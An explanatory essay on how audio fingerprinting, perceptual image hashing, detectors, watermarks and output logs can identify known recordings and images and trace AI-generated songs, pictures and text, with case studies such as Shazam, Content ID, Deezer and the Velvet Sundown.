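People could use their phones to identify a song playing in a pub more than twenty years before any streaming service labelled AI music. Recognising a known recording is easier than telling whether a new one is AI-generated, but companies and volunteers have done it at very large scale. Their experience shows what automated matching can establish, how people correct its mistakes, and what music recognition relies on that AI detection lacks.

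### How a phone recognises a song

Wang, in *An Industrial-Strength Audio Search Algorithm*, a paper from 2003, explained how the phone service Shazam finds one recording among 1.8 million. The method has four steps:

1. Compute a spectrogram and keep only its peaks, the points with more energy than everything around them. Record the time and frequency of each peak and ignore its loudness.
2. Pair each peak with several others nearby. Turn each pair into a code made of the two frequencies and the time between them.
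3. Look up the sample's codes in an index of the codes from every song in the catalogue. Whenever a code agrees, subtract its time in the sample from its time in the song.
4. For each song, count how many agreeing codes give the same difference. If enough do, declare a match.

Suppose someone starts recording a minute into a song. A code heard two seconds into the recording occurs 62 seconds into the song, and one heard at seven seconds occurs at 67. Both give a difference of 60 seconds, as does every other code that survived the noise. A wrong song may contain some of the same codes, but at unrelated times, so the differences scatter.

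Pairing the peaks makes the codes much more specific. A single frequency, stored in 10 bits, can take 1,024 values, whereas two frequencies and a time gap can take more than a billion. The drawback is that a code survives only if both its peaks do. If noise leaves each peak with a 30% chance of surviving, a given pair has only a 9% chance. But if each peak has ten partners, the chance that it survives along with at least one of them is

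p × [1 − (1 − p)¹⁰] = 0.3 × [1 − 0.7¹⁰] ≈ 0.29

so the system loses very little. Wang estimated that pairing made the search about 10,000 times faster and took about ten times the storage.

Wang tested the system on 250 excerpts mixed with noise from a busy pub, using a catalogue of 10,000 songs. It still recognised half of the 15-second excerpts when the noise had about eight times the power of the music. With five-second excerpts, it could recognise half only when the noise had no more than about twice the power of the music.

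### Why chance matches are rare

A few codes will match by chance in almost any search, but those chance matches seldom share the same time difference. Suppose 20 of a sample's codes also occur in a wrong song, scattered at random over 2,000 equally likely time differences. The probability that at least five of them share one difference is about one in a billion. Even with a million wrong songs in the catalogue, the chance that this happens in any of them is about one in 1,000. If the sample has 1,000 codes and only 2% survive, the right song still has 20 matches at one time difference. Wang found that 1–2% survival could be enough to identify a song.

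Music repeats itself, so chance agreements are not independent. Wang therefore collected the scores that wrong songs received, allowed for the size of the catalogue, and set the threshold to give an acceptable false positive rate, such as 0.01%. AI detectors can use the same procedure, but it is harder to get right because their developers need human music that resembles what people will upload next year, whereas a recogniser's developers can look up whether a match was wrong.

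Some of Shazam's apparent errors turned out to be correct matches. When users reported false matches, Wang often found that one artist had sampled or plagiarised the other. The system can also pick the right version from several performances that sound identical to a listener. It was not designed to recognise live performances, so when it identified a few artists in concert, Wang suspected they were lip-synching.

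Wang's tests covered noise and phone compression but not changes of pitch or speed, though their effects can be predicted from how the codes are built. Playing a song 5% faster moves a peak from 1,000 to 1,050 Hz. If 1,024 steps cover the range up to 4,000 Hz, the peak moves about 13 steps, so the code no longer matches the one in the index. A pitch shift that keeps the song's length also changes both frequencies and has the same result. Changing only the tempo by 5% keeps the frequencies but changes the gaps. It also makes the time difference drift by about 0.75 seconds over a 15-second sample, so the codes that still match no longer share nearly the same time difference.

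Engineers can make matching more tolerant, but this raises the risk of false matches. A code could store the ratio between the two frequencies, which a pitch shift does not change, but a ratio carries less information than two frequencies and would match by chance more often. Searching with the sample at many different speeds would also work, though each extra search adds another chance of a false match. YouTube describes the same conflict in its own system. Some users shift the pitch of their audio to avoid recognition, and the company says that if it loosened the matching too far, it would catch works that are merely similar.

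### An archive built by volunteers

Shazam's catalogue belongs to a company, but volunteers have also built a large one. MusicBrainz is a free online encyclopedia of recorded music, and AcoustID is an open service that links audio fingerprints to its entries. According to AcoustID (2015), the service started with an empty database in October 2010 and took about two years to catch up with the one it replaced, which covered 4.4 million recordings. After five years it could identify 8.3 million recordings, or 54% of those in MusicBrainz at the time. MusicBrainz had grown to 38.8 million recordings by May, according to its *Database statistics* (2026).

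Many contributors are tidying their own music collections. According to MusicBrainz's *AcoustID*, a program called Picard computes a file's fingerprint and looks it up. If AcoustID does not know the fingerprint, the user finds the recording another way, such as searching by title, and can then submit the fingerprint with the answer. The next person with that recording gets an automatic match. AcoustID's *Database* offers everyone daily updated downloads of the fingerprints and their links to MusicBrainz, so outsiders can inspect the whole archive or build something else from it.

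AcoustID makes predictable mistakes. MusicBrainz's *Guides / AcoustID* warns of wrong matches with karaoke and instrumental versions, and with radio edits that differ only by a bleeped-out word. The fingerprint covers only the first two minutes, so it can't distinguish recordings that differ only after that point. The opposite error also occurs. Sonny and Cher's "I Got You Babe" has 28 AcoustIDs, almost certainly because slightly different versions appeared on different releases.

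A user who is sure that a fingerprint is linked to the wrong recording can unlink them, and anyone who disagrees can restore the link. They can settle the disagreement by playing the files.

Most changes to the encyclopedia itself are open to a vote. According to MusicBrainz's *Voting*, a change normally stays open for seven days, or until three people have voted the same way. After seven days it takes effect if the votes in favour outnumber those against, or if nobody has voted against it, so a change that gets no votes passes.

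Only 0.2% of the 140 million changes so far have lost a vote, but this is weak evidence that the rest are right. In one week in May 2026, 3,382 people made changes and 176 voted. Volunteers proposed about 380,000 changes and cast fewer than 18,000 votes, enough for at most one change in 20. Community Notes on X, by contrast, hides a note until raters approve it. Accepting unopposed changes is reasonable for album titles and track lengths, where errors do little harm, but it would be a poor rule for a label claiming that a musician's work came from a machine.

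MusicBrainz does contain some labels of that kind, but they are hard to use. In *AI music recognition in Roon*, a discussion among users of a music player, one participant found 83 variations of the tag for AI music and too few labelled artists to rely on. Another said that people who add AI music in bulk often ignore the guidelines. Volunteers could agree on a single tag fairly easily, but they would still need to agree on what evidence justifies applying it.

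### Matching when money is at stake

YouTube's Content ID compares uploads with reference files from approved rightsholders, such as record labels and film studios. When it finds a match, it claims the video for the rightsholder, who can have it blocked or collect its advertising revenue. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* gives the figures from the company's latest transparency report:

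| Content ID in 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Claims | 2,502,941,368 |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12,840,608 (0.51%) |
| Disputes that uploaders won | 67.42% |
| Further appeals that uploaders won | 75% |
| Claims left for the rightsholder to take to court | 10,698 |

Rightsholders filed lawsuits over fewer than 1% of the claims in the last row. They chose to earn money from more than 90% of all claims rather than have the videos removed, which may help explain why so few uploaders objected.

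Uploaders won about 8.7 million disputes, or 0.35% of all claims, but this is not the system's error rate. Some undisputed claims were probably wrong too, because an uploader may not understand the process or care about a few cents of advertising revenue. An uploader can also win because the rightsholder never responded, which does not prove that the claim was wrong. The number of complaints about an AI detector would be just as poor a measure of its mistakes.

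Many disputes are about who owns a recording or may use it, rather than whether two recordings match. Content ID may correctly find that two soundtracks are identical even though the uploader has a licence, or the company that supplied the reference file does not own the song. YouTube limits access to the system partly because of false ownership claims, and only 4,454 rightsholders used it in 2025. Far more people can use YouTube's public form for removal requests, and its reviewers judged that more than 6% of those requests probably made false claims of ownership.

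In the second half of 2023, uploaders disputed 0.97% of the claims that rightsholders made by hand through Content ID, more than twice the 0.42% rate for automatic claims. The manual claims are probably harder cases, because people make them mostly where the automatic system has found nothing.

AI labels raise a similar difficulty, because a platform may be wrong to treat an upload as fraud even when a detector correctly identifies the song as AI-generated.

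### The Velvet Sundown

The Velvet Sundown released *Floating on Echoes* on 5 June 2025 and *Dust and Silence* on 20 June. The band's songs appeared in Spotify's playlists, including one of music from the Vietnam War era. Journalists were prompted to investigate when the Reddit users couldn't find the band's members. By 30 June the band had 474,341 monthly listeners, according to The Next Web's *A viral band on Spotify is probably AI* (2025), and the figure soon passed a million.

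Deezer introduced its labels for AI music the day *Dust and Silence* appeared. The Fader's *The Velvet Sundown’s AI saga is 2025’s weirdest music story* (2025) reports that Deezer's page for the album warned that AI might have created some of the tracks. The notice was evidence about the sound itself, but it did not identify the tracks or the generator.

A second detector, from the French audio company Ircam Amplify, supplied both. The trade publication Music Ally asked the company to test the album, and a forum thread called *AI artists on Spotify* quotes the results. The tool classed 12 of the 13 tracks as AI-generated, ten of them with a confidence of 100 out of 100, and identified Suno as the suspected source of all 12. It classed the remaining track as not AI, with a confidence of 73. That song may have had a different origin, or the tool may have missed it. Ircam Amplify missed 28.9%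 of the unedited AI tracks in *MUSEBENCH*.

A reporter for the Associated Press (2025) later tried the same company's detector on a few songs generated with Suno. It put the probability of AI at between 81.8% and 98% and correctly identified Suno as the generator. The sample was too small to establish an error rate, but the reporter knew where the songs came from, while nobody outside the band could confirm the origin of *Dust and Silence*.

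On 2 July Andrew Frelon, the impostor with the fake account, told *Rolling Stone* that the band had used Suno and that the project was an "art hoax". The band disowned him, and he confessed the next day. His story could easily have passed for independent confirmation of Ircam Amplify's result about Suno, but he had no inside knowledge.

On 5 July the band's official accounts described it as a "synthetic music project", with human creative direction and music composed and voiced with the support of AI. The admission supported the detectors' main finding. But the statement quoted by The Fader does not specify how much of the work people did. It also does not name a generator, so the attribution to Suno still depends on Ircam Amplify's test.

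Spotify has since addressed the artist's persona, the part of the case that listeners noticed first. Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) reports that the service will review whether an artist's name, identity or pictures appear to be AI-generated. The label covers only the persona, so a real singer who releases only generated songs would not need one.

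### A streaming service that sells its detector

When Deezer (2025) announced its labels, fully AI-generated songs made up 18% of daily uploads, or more than 20,000 tracks. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports about 90,000 a day in June 2026, more than four times as many as a year earlier and more than half of all new uploads on peak days. By October the company had labelled over 14 million albums, according to Wendel, and was preparing a switch that lets users hide all AI music.

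People seldom listen to these songs, which account for 1–3% of streams on Deezer. The company found that up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. In these cases, someone had inflated the play counts to collect royalties. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and pays nothing for fraudulent streams. In July 2026 it announced that it would also remove AI tracks used for fraud, and any that nobody had streamed for six months.

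The last rule makes a wrong label more serious. A new musician whose song Deezer wrongly labels loses recommendations that might have brought listeners, so the song is more likely to go six months without a stream. Deezer says its detector, which looks for artifacts of the generator in the sound, wrongly flags fewer than one human-made track in 10,000. If Deezer receives about 90,000 human-made tracks a day, that would mean up to nine wrong flags a day, or roughly 3,300 a year. The retrained copy in *MUSEBENCH* wrongly flagged 5.6% of older, unfamiliar music, which would be about 5,000 tracks a day at the same volume. The gap between these rates is wide enough to justify an independent test of Deezer's own detector, even though the copy is not the system Deezer runs.

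Deezer labels albums rather than individual tracks, which it says further reduces errors. An album with one generated song and nine human ones also gets the label, and listeners who see only the label cannot tell which song triggered it.

Deezer's free scanner, open since June 2026 to users of 20 streaming services, checks the playlists in any account they connect. Deezer (2026) reported at the launch that 43% of people switching to its service already had AI tracks in their playlists. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) gives a figure of nearly 57% for more than 53,000 people who joined in October. These people chose to move to a service known for labelling AI music, so they may not represent listeners elsewhere. The figures also include people with only one AI track in a large collection.

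The announcement of the free scanner includes instructions for switching to Deezer. The company has also licensed the detector to other businesses since January 2026. It has run tests with the French rights organisation Sacem, and Billboard uses the tool to find AI songs in its charts. Deezer therefore gains customers when people worry about AI music and trust its detector.

That is a reason to look closely at Deezer's headline numbers. The company often says that 97% of people could not tell AI music from human music in a blind test with two AI songs and one real one. If passing meant classifying all three correctly, someone guessing at random on each song would pass 12.5% of the time. A 3% pass rate would then mean that the chosen songs misled people, but it would not show that listeners in general can only guess.

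A detector can be accurate even if the company selling it has a commercial interest, and that interest may keep the company investing in it. Tidal also plans to detect and label fully AI-generated music, and this competition could help buyers check the company's claims. Before choosing a detector, a rights organisation can test several on songs whose origin it knows.

### A new song has no original

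Shazam, AcoustID and Content ID cannot match a song that Suno has just generated, because their databases don't contain the original. Developers of music generators could close this gap by computing a content fingerprint for each generated song and adding it to a shared database. A streaming service could then check new uploads against that database, and the developer could produce the original file if anyone disputed a match.

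Storage would not be a serious obstacle. Each code in Wang's index takes eight bytes, including the song's identity and the code's position in the song. If a song yields 20,000 codes, it needs 160 kilobytes, and the 90,000 AI songs that reach Deezer each day would add about 14 gigabytes. Generators produce many more songs than users upload, but a developer could wait to register a song until someone downloads it.

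A bigger problem is that the registry would not cover every generated song. Anyone can run an open music model at home without registering anything, and developers may decline to join. The absence of a match would therefore not be evidence that a song is human-made. Someone could also change the pitch of a registered song before uploading it, which might cause both the registry and a spectral detector to miss it.

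A registry could also mislabel a musician's own recording as AI-generated. Suppose a user uploads an unreleased recording to a generator and asks for a slight variation. If the registered output is close enough to the original, the musician's later release could match it. Content ID has a similar weakness when someone supplies a reference file for music they do not own. A musician with an earlier dated file could win the dispute if the registry had a process for raising it.

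Some services instead ask whoever delivers the music to disclose AI use. Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music launches AI transparency tags* reports that Apple lets labels and distributors decide what counts as AI-generated and relies on them to tag it. Tags can cover songs from any generator and can record details that no fingerprint would reveal, such as that AI wrote the lyrics but not the melody. But tagging depends on honesty, and someone uploading thousands of songs to collect fraudulent royalties has little reason to declare them.

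Deezer could also share fingerprints of the songs it has flagged, so that other services could recognise copies without a detector of their own. Those services would then repeat any wrong flag against a musician. AcoustID's design suggests a partial remedy. It stores each fingerprint separately from the claim about which recording it belongs to, and users can withdraw the claim without deleting the fingerprint. An archive of AI songs could likewise record the reason for each label, such as a detector's score, the artist's admission or the generator's log. Another service could then accept that two files match but reject the label.

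## What does image tracing teach?

Image matching works much like song recognition. It uses a content fingerprint called a perceptual hash and can only find copies of images already in its archive. Fact-checkers and child-protection organisations have used such matching for years, and people who investigate scientific papers look for reused figures by eye and with software. Some of what they have learned also applies to AI-generated images.

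### From a picture to 25 bits

Computers use another kind of code, the cryptographic hash, to check whether two files are identical. Changing a single pixel changes the hash completely, so anyone can hide a copy from this check by saving it in another format. Small changes to a picture should change its perceptual hash only a little.

Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), published by the British communications regulator, gives a simplified example:

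1. Turn the photograph grey and shrink it.
2. Divide it into a grid of five by five squares and average the brightness within each.
3. Write 1 for a square that is brighter than the average of all the squares and 0 for one that is darker.
4. Join the 25 digits together.

The photograph in the example gives the code 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011. Suppose a compressed copy gives 01000 01010 01110 01111 11010. The codes differ in two of their 25 bits, so a program that accepts up to three differences will recognise the copy.

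This threshold determines which mistakes the program makes. If the bits of unrelated pictures behaved like independent coin tosses, two codes would differ in 12 or 13 places on average. The probability that they differ in at most T places would be

P = [C(25, 0) + C(25, 1) + … + C(25, T)] / 2²⁵

where C(25, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits from 25. With a threshold of three, the probability is about 1 in 12,800, so a search through a million unrelated pictures would produce about 78 false matches. A threshold of five would also find copies that differ in four or five bits, but the same search would produce about 2,000 false matches.

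The right balance between false positives and missed copies depends on who handles the mistakes. According to earlier work cited in *phaser perceptual hashing algorithms evaluation and results*, a 1% false positive rate is excessive for forensic use because it would overwhelm examiners, but missing 1% of copies might be acceptable.

### PDQ on real pictures

Working systems use longer codes. PDQ's code has 256 bits, one for each of 256 coarse patterns of light and dark. A bit is 1 if its pattern is among the stronger half in the picture, and 0 otherwise. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) announced PDQ's free release and credited an older hash, pHash, as its inspiration. PDQ's developers suggest treating two pictures as copies if at most 30 of the 256 bits (about 12%) differ.

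McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, compared 250,000 photographs with altered copies, and also compared about 50 million pairs of unrelated photographs. The table gives the average share of bits that differed for PDQ and for NeuralHash, a 96-bit code that Apple computes with a neural network:

| Second picture | PDQ | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|
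| Heavily compressed copy | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Copy enlarged by half | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Small thumbnail | 7.2% | 8.1% |
| Copy with a small watermark | 10.3% | 5.5% |
| Copy with 5% cropped from each side | 32.6% | 6.1% |
| Copy with a black border | 39.5% | 7.6% |
| Mirrored copy | 49.8% | 28.2% |
| Unrelated photograph | 50.0% | 49.7% |

PDQ works well on images that have been compressed or resized, which platforms do automatically, but it scores a mirrored copy like an unrelated picture. A threshold high enough to catch most copies with added borders would be close to the range of distances between unrelated photographs.

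Police had similar results with real case files. In *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019) tested PDQ on 225,887 images from Australian child-abuse investigations. At the usual threshold, it recognised 99.96% of copies saved in a new file format but missed just over half of copies with a large, opaque logo in the corner. Cropping away less than 5% of an image could also prevent a match.

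*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) ran a harder test on 98,985 images, mostly product photographs. It set each method's threshold to allow one false match per ten million comparisons. PDQ found 49.5% of the altered copies, but none of those rotated by 15 degrees or cropped to 70% of their width and height. DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, found 65.0% of all the altered copies. When the researchers placed a picture inside a screenshot template, the best method retrieved 18% of the originals and the hashes retrieved none. This is a serious gap for anyone tracing viral images, because people often share a screenshot of a post instead of the picture itself.

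False matches also become more common as an archive grows. If an archive holds N images and each comparison has a probability p of a false match, a search produces N × p false matches on average. With a false-match rate of one in ten million, an archive of ten million images would produce about one false match per search. Kazempourradi and colleagues calculate that an archive of this size needs a rate of one in a billion to keep false matches below 1% of searches.

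Long codes do not guarantee such low rates, because real pictures share simple layouts. If PDQ's bits were independent coin tosses, an unrelated picture would come within 30 bits about once in 10³⁸ comparisons. But *MONET* (2026), which describes a large image collection for training generators, found that the 64-bit pHash gave a bee, a bird and a coffee mug on plain backgrounds codes that differed by a single bit. *MONET* added a second check with a learned model, partly to recover from such errors.

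Missed copies are harder to notice because nobody reviews them. *Dataset Collections* (2026) describes a manual check of 5,000 medical images, each paired with its closest candidate. About 99% of the pairs that the program flagged were duplicates, so someone who reviewed only those pairs would have thought the program almost perfect. But about a quarter of the sampled pairs that it had not flagged were also duplicates.

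### NeuralHash and the faces that matched

In 2021 Apple proposed using NeuralHash to check users' photographs against known images of child sexual abuse before upload to its cloud storage. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) showed that only minor visible changes were needed to give one picture the same NeuralHash code as another. An attacker could in principle have sent someone an innocent-looking picture that matched an illegal one.

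As further safeguards, Apple's full system would have flagged an account only after several matches (around 30, according to its engineers), and a person would then have reviewed them. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year. It withdrew the plan after strong criticism over privacy and security.

Different photographs can share a hash code even when nobody has altered them, too. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel computed NeuralHash codes for 202,599 celebrity portraits and found 12 collisions between clearly different pictures. The first appeared after about 70,000 portraits. If the code's 96 bits were independent, it should have taken about 280 trillion. The same number of pictures without people produced no collisions, so testing only on landscapes would not have revealed the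 problem. Apple reproduced the results.

They also tested PhotoDNA, the Microsoft system that many platforms use to find abuse images. It measures distance on a different scale, and earlier research had recommended a threshold between 150 and 175. The portraits included at least 4,629 images that should have matched another:

| PhotoDNA threshold | False matches | Copies missed |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 | 24.1% |
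| 175 | 32 | 17.8% |

The looser threshold found 294 more copies and made 31 more false matches.

The European Commission has quoted an estimate that PhotoDNA makes at most one false match in 50 billion. The one false match among the 202,599 portraits, which form about 20.5 billion pairs, gives a rate not far from that estimate. A platform, however, compares each upload with a whole list. If the list held three million images, one false match per 20.5 billion comparisons would mean one for roughly every 6,800 portraits uploaded. Anyone who quotes an error rate therefore needs to specify whether it is per comparison or per upload. The 6,800 figure is itself uncertain, because a single error is too little evidence for a precise rate and celebrity portraits may not resemble the images on a real list.

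### Fact-checkers look for an earlier copy

Search engines such as Google Images and TinEye use hashing, along with other methods, to find earlier copies of a picture. They also store the address of each page where they found the image and when they found it. The Azerbaijani fact-checking site Faktyoxla advises readers to use these search engines to find out when someone first uploaded a picture, where it has spread, and whether a fact-checker has already examined it.

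In an example from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), altered pictures of a billboard circulated in sub-Saharan Africa, Sweden and Finland, some with racist or anti-immigrant messages. All came from one photograph of a campaign against sexual abuse that Médecins Sans Frontières had run in Liberia. Once an investigator finds that photograph, readers can compare the slogans themselves and don't need to trust a detector.

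Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI* said in April 2025 that the organisation did not routinely use AI detectors because it had not found them reliable. Staff instead relied on reverse image search, looked for inconsistencies, asked whether the scene was plausible, and consulted forensic experts.

Image tracing works well when someone has used AI to alter a real photograph, because the original shows what changed. It can also show that no current image generator made a picture, for example when a reliable archive holds a copy from 2015.

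A wholly generated image has no original photograph to find, but its earliest copy may lead to the account that first posted it, which may belong to the maker. If the post is in a forum for users of one generator, the maker may have named the model or included the prompt. Such a post is much better evidence for attribution than the texture of a compressed copy. But the earliest copy in a search engine may not be the first, because the picture could have started in a private chat. The person who posted it may also have copied it and removed the maker's explanation.

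The OSINTion's *OSINT Techniques for Verifying AI-Generated Media* warns investigators that reverse image search works very differently on AI-generated pictures. A search for a newly generated picture may return no results, but so may a search for a photograph taken an hour ago. An empty search is therefore weak evidence of whether a picture is AI-generated.

### Reused figures in scientific papers

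Scientific papers often include pictures of cells, tissue or laboratory tests as evidence. If the same picture appears twice with labels for different experiments, at least one label is probably wrong. For *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016) examined the figures in 20,621 papers by eye. They found problems in 3.8% of the papers, and at least half of these had features that suggested deliberate manipulation.

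The rate varies greatly between collections. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* found problems in 40% of articles on a type of bleeding around the brain. It cites other studies with rates of 6.1% for one journal and 19% for preclinical research on depression. These studies did not all count the same things, so the figures do not show that misconduct increased from 3.8% to 40%.

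Volunteers now do much of this work and often post their findings on PubPeer, a website for public comments on papers. They can place two pictures side by side and mark the matching parts. Anyone can repeat the comparison, including the authors, who may be able to explain an honest mix-up. The volunteer does not need to prove why the pictures match. The journal can ask for the original data and decide whether to correct or retract the paper.

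Journals do not always act on good evidence. The study of brain-bleeding research reports that publishers seldom make corrections. Some publishers check for duplicated images before publication. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* describes how the American Society for Microbiology adopted screening software, and argues that finding problems early saves staff much of the work of correcting and retracting papers later.

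The same article describes AI-generated figures as a growing concern, particularly those from paper mills, which are businesses that sell fabricated papers. Duplicate screening can catch a mill that sells one generated figure to several customers, but it will miss one that generates a new figure for each customer. In that case, a journal can still ask for the original microscope files, which give it evidence that outsiders can't get from the published figure.

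Scientific investigators also separate observations from accusations. They can report that two panels are identical, which readers can check, without accusing the author of fraud, which requires more evidence. Someone tracing a political fake could likewise publish that it matches a picture from an earlier account without claiming that the politician who shared it knew where it came from.

### Lists that a person has confirmed

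Child-protection organisations cannot publish their evidence in this way, because the images are illegal and showing them would harm the victims again. They share hashes instead. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had collected 3,224,085 hashes by the end of 2025, according to its *All-time hash data*, covering about three million images and 175,000 videos. It added 317,101 that year. Its 54 subscribing members can use the list to block copies without viewing or storing the originals.

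A person looks at every image before IWF adds it to the list. IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* describes a team of 14 assessors and a separate quality team of five. The quality team reports to a different director, so the manager in charge of the assessments does not also control the people who check them. INHOPE's *Annual Report 2025* counts 57 member hotlines in the wider network, across 52 countries, and reports that they exchanged more than 4.7 million suspected records.

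A human decision about the original does not prevent a false match later. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite Meta's reported false positive rate for 2024, which was 0.12% after appeals. That rate depends on human review and appeals, so it doesn't measure how often matching alone would be wrong. Outsiders also have trouble checking a secret database. Ofcom notes that users of perceptual hashing have to trust databases that may be difficult to scrutinise.

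These lists can stop known AI-generated material as effectively as they stop any other known image. But they cannot recognise a new item until someone has found and assessed it, and new items are appearing quickly. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) reports that IWF analysts found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024.

A list of AI images for general use would be harder to build than a list of abuse images. An abuse image is listed because of what it shows, which an assessor can usually see. Nobody can reliably tell by looking whether AI made an ordinary portrait, so a reviewer's approval would add little unless the reviewer had better evidence, such as the maker's admission or the original photograph.

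The work would also require many assessors. IWF staff assessed 514,831 images and videos in 2025, or about 37,000 for each of the 14 assessors if they did all of it. At that pace, a service that received 90,000 new AI items a day, as Deezer does with songs, would need about 900 assessors. A shared list therefore makes more sense for the relatively few fakes that spread widely than for everything a generator produces.

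### What an archive of AI images would catch

Outsiders can already look up some known fakes. When fact-checkers publish an image with their verdict, a reverse image search can lead later readers to it. Notes on X are another starting point, since Chrysidis and colleagues have already used them to build CONVEX. Research collections such as OpenFake contain images of known origin, but they are meant for training and testing detectors, so they will not include fakes that go viral later.

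The share of circulating fakes that an archive catches depends on two things:

share caught = share already in the archive × share of those copies that match

If an archive held 60% of the fakes in circulation and used a hash that recognised 49.5% of altered copies, it would catch about 30%. With DINOv2's 65.0%, it would catch 39%. The 60% is an assumption, and measuring the real figure would require a separate sample of viral fakes, including some that nobody had reported when they began to spread.

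Volunteers on X typically took about half a day to write a first note on an AI image, so an archive based on notes would miss many early copies. Better matching would help only with copies posted after the image was archived.

*Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) proposes combining a perceptual hash with AI detection, which could help with images that the archive lacks. It found that neural-network hashes generally resisted attacks better than classifiers did. Its hash compresses DINOv2's output to 96 bits, which saves storage but discards much of what the full model can distinguish. When Kazempourradi and colleagues tested DINOHash, a hash of this kind, it found only 23.7% of altered copies at their strict threshold.

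Another difficulty is that a generator can produce many similar pictures from one prompt. Online shops have the same problem with near-identical products. When Kazempourradi and colleagues counted recoloured versions of a design as different items, they had to make the thresholds much stricter, and PDQ's success rate fell from 49.5% to 21.4%. An archive of AI images would therefore need a rule for when two variations count as the same fake.

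An archive of AI images, like a registry of generated songs, could mislabel a human original. If someone uses AI to change one face in a crowd, the real photograph's hash may match that of the listed fake. A stricter comparison of small details may not prevent this. Kazempourradi and colleagues added one and found that many of the remaining false matches passed it because the pictures shared most of their content. The archive should keep the original beside the altered version, and a person should compare both with any new match.

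### Who checks, and who decides

In all three communities, a match prompts a person to look more closely. Fact-checkers and scientific investigators then publish the evidence whenever they can. For an AI image, they would link to the earliest copy, give its date and explain why they think AI made it. A detector score alone would not be enough, since readers could not repeat the reasoning. Where the material must remain secret, outside auditors could inspect a sample of the list.

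As with songs, confirming a match does not show that the label is correct, so someone who disputes the label needs a review of the evidence behind it.

Someone other than the investigator should decide on punishment or removal. Journals make these decisions in science, and platforms usually make them when fact-checkers identify a fake. This separation protects the accused from an investigator attached to a theory, but it also lets an organisation ignore embarrassing evidence, as publishers may do when they leave flawed papers uncorrected. A platform could make such inaction easier to notice by publishing how many documented reports it received, how many it acted on, and how many labels it later withdrew.

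## What can only the developer supply?

If a fact-checker finds no earlier copy of a suspicious picture and a forensic detector gives an inconclusive score, the developer of the suspected model may still be able to determine whether it produced the picture. The developer may hold the key to a watermark, a log of the model's outputs, and account details that link an output to a user. Laws that took effect in Europe and California in 2026 give outsiders some access to watermark detection, but almost none to logs or account details.

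### The key to a watermark

A language model often has several equally good ways to continue a sentence. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and…", where "overcast" and "grey" would both work. Ordinarily the choice between them depends on a random number. With the watermark, it depends instead on a calculation based on a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can repeat the calculation and count how often the text agrees with it.

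Suppose a text contains n choices between two equally good words. Without a watermark, the text agrees with the key about half the time. If the watermark raises this to 60%, the number of agreements typically exceeds chance by this many standard deviations:

z = (0.6n − 0.5n) / (0.5√n) = 0.2√n

With 136 choices, a typical watermarked text scores 2.33, which only about 1% of unmarked texts exceed.

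A watermark depends more on how many real word choices the model has than on how many words it writes. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so the watermark can't influence the next word. Proofreading also gives the model few choices, because most of the words are the writer's own.

OpenAI uses a different text watermark, called textGrain. It prepares several adjusted sets of word probabilities that average to the model's original ones, and a key determines which set the model uses. OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open source, which would help outsiders study the method, but they would still need OpenAI's key to check a text.

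*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%, but 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words. A positive result therefore multiplies the odds that an OpenAI model was involved by about 80 for an unedited passage and by about 17 for an edited one. In OpenAI's own test of the 24 official EU languages, also at a 1% false positive rate, detection ranged from 42.2% for Romanian to 69.0% for Spanish before the company strengthened the weaker marks.

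### Logs of past outputs

A developer that stores its model's outputs can search them for a disputed text. Krishna and colleagues proposed this in 2023 as a defence against paraphrasing. Their own paraphraser had cut the share of AI texts that DetectGPT caught from 70.3% to 4.6%. Their search system compared the text with every stored output, by meaning or by shared words, and reported the closest match.

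Suppose a model writes "The council approved the bridge on Monday despite protests over its cost", and a paraphraser turns this into "Councillors backed the new bridge on Monday, although residents objected to the price". The style may look human, but the facts still match the stored sentence. A search of 15 million stored outputs identified 80–97% of paraphrased texts and wrongly flagged 1% of human ones. The models that generated the texts were much weaker than current ones, but better prose would not defeat the search, because it does not rely on clumsy or mechanical writing.

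Only the developer can compile such a log, and even the developer could mistake one account of an event for another when searching it. This risk grows with the number of stored texts. Letting outsiders search the log would also threaten privacy, because they could check whether a colleague had used the chatbot to write a particular complaint.

European rules do not require developers to keep a log of what their systems generate. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) drafted to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, makes logging and content fingerprinting optional and does not accept them as a substitute for marking. Companies that sign the Code and keep a log must let users control what it records and how long it keeps each record, so the record of a disputed output may already be gone.

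### The link to a user

OpenAI, like Anthropic, states that its marks contain nothing about the user. A developer may still be able to find the account that produced the content in its records, if it kept them. Giving each customer a separate watermark key would be another way to identify the customer, but checking a text against many keys requires much stronger evidence for a match.

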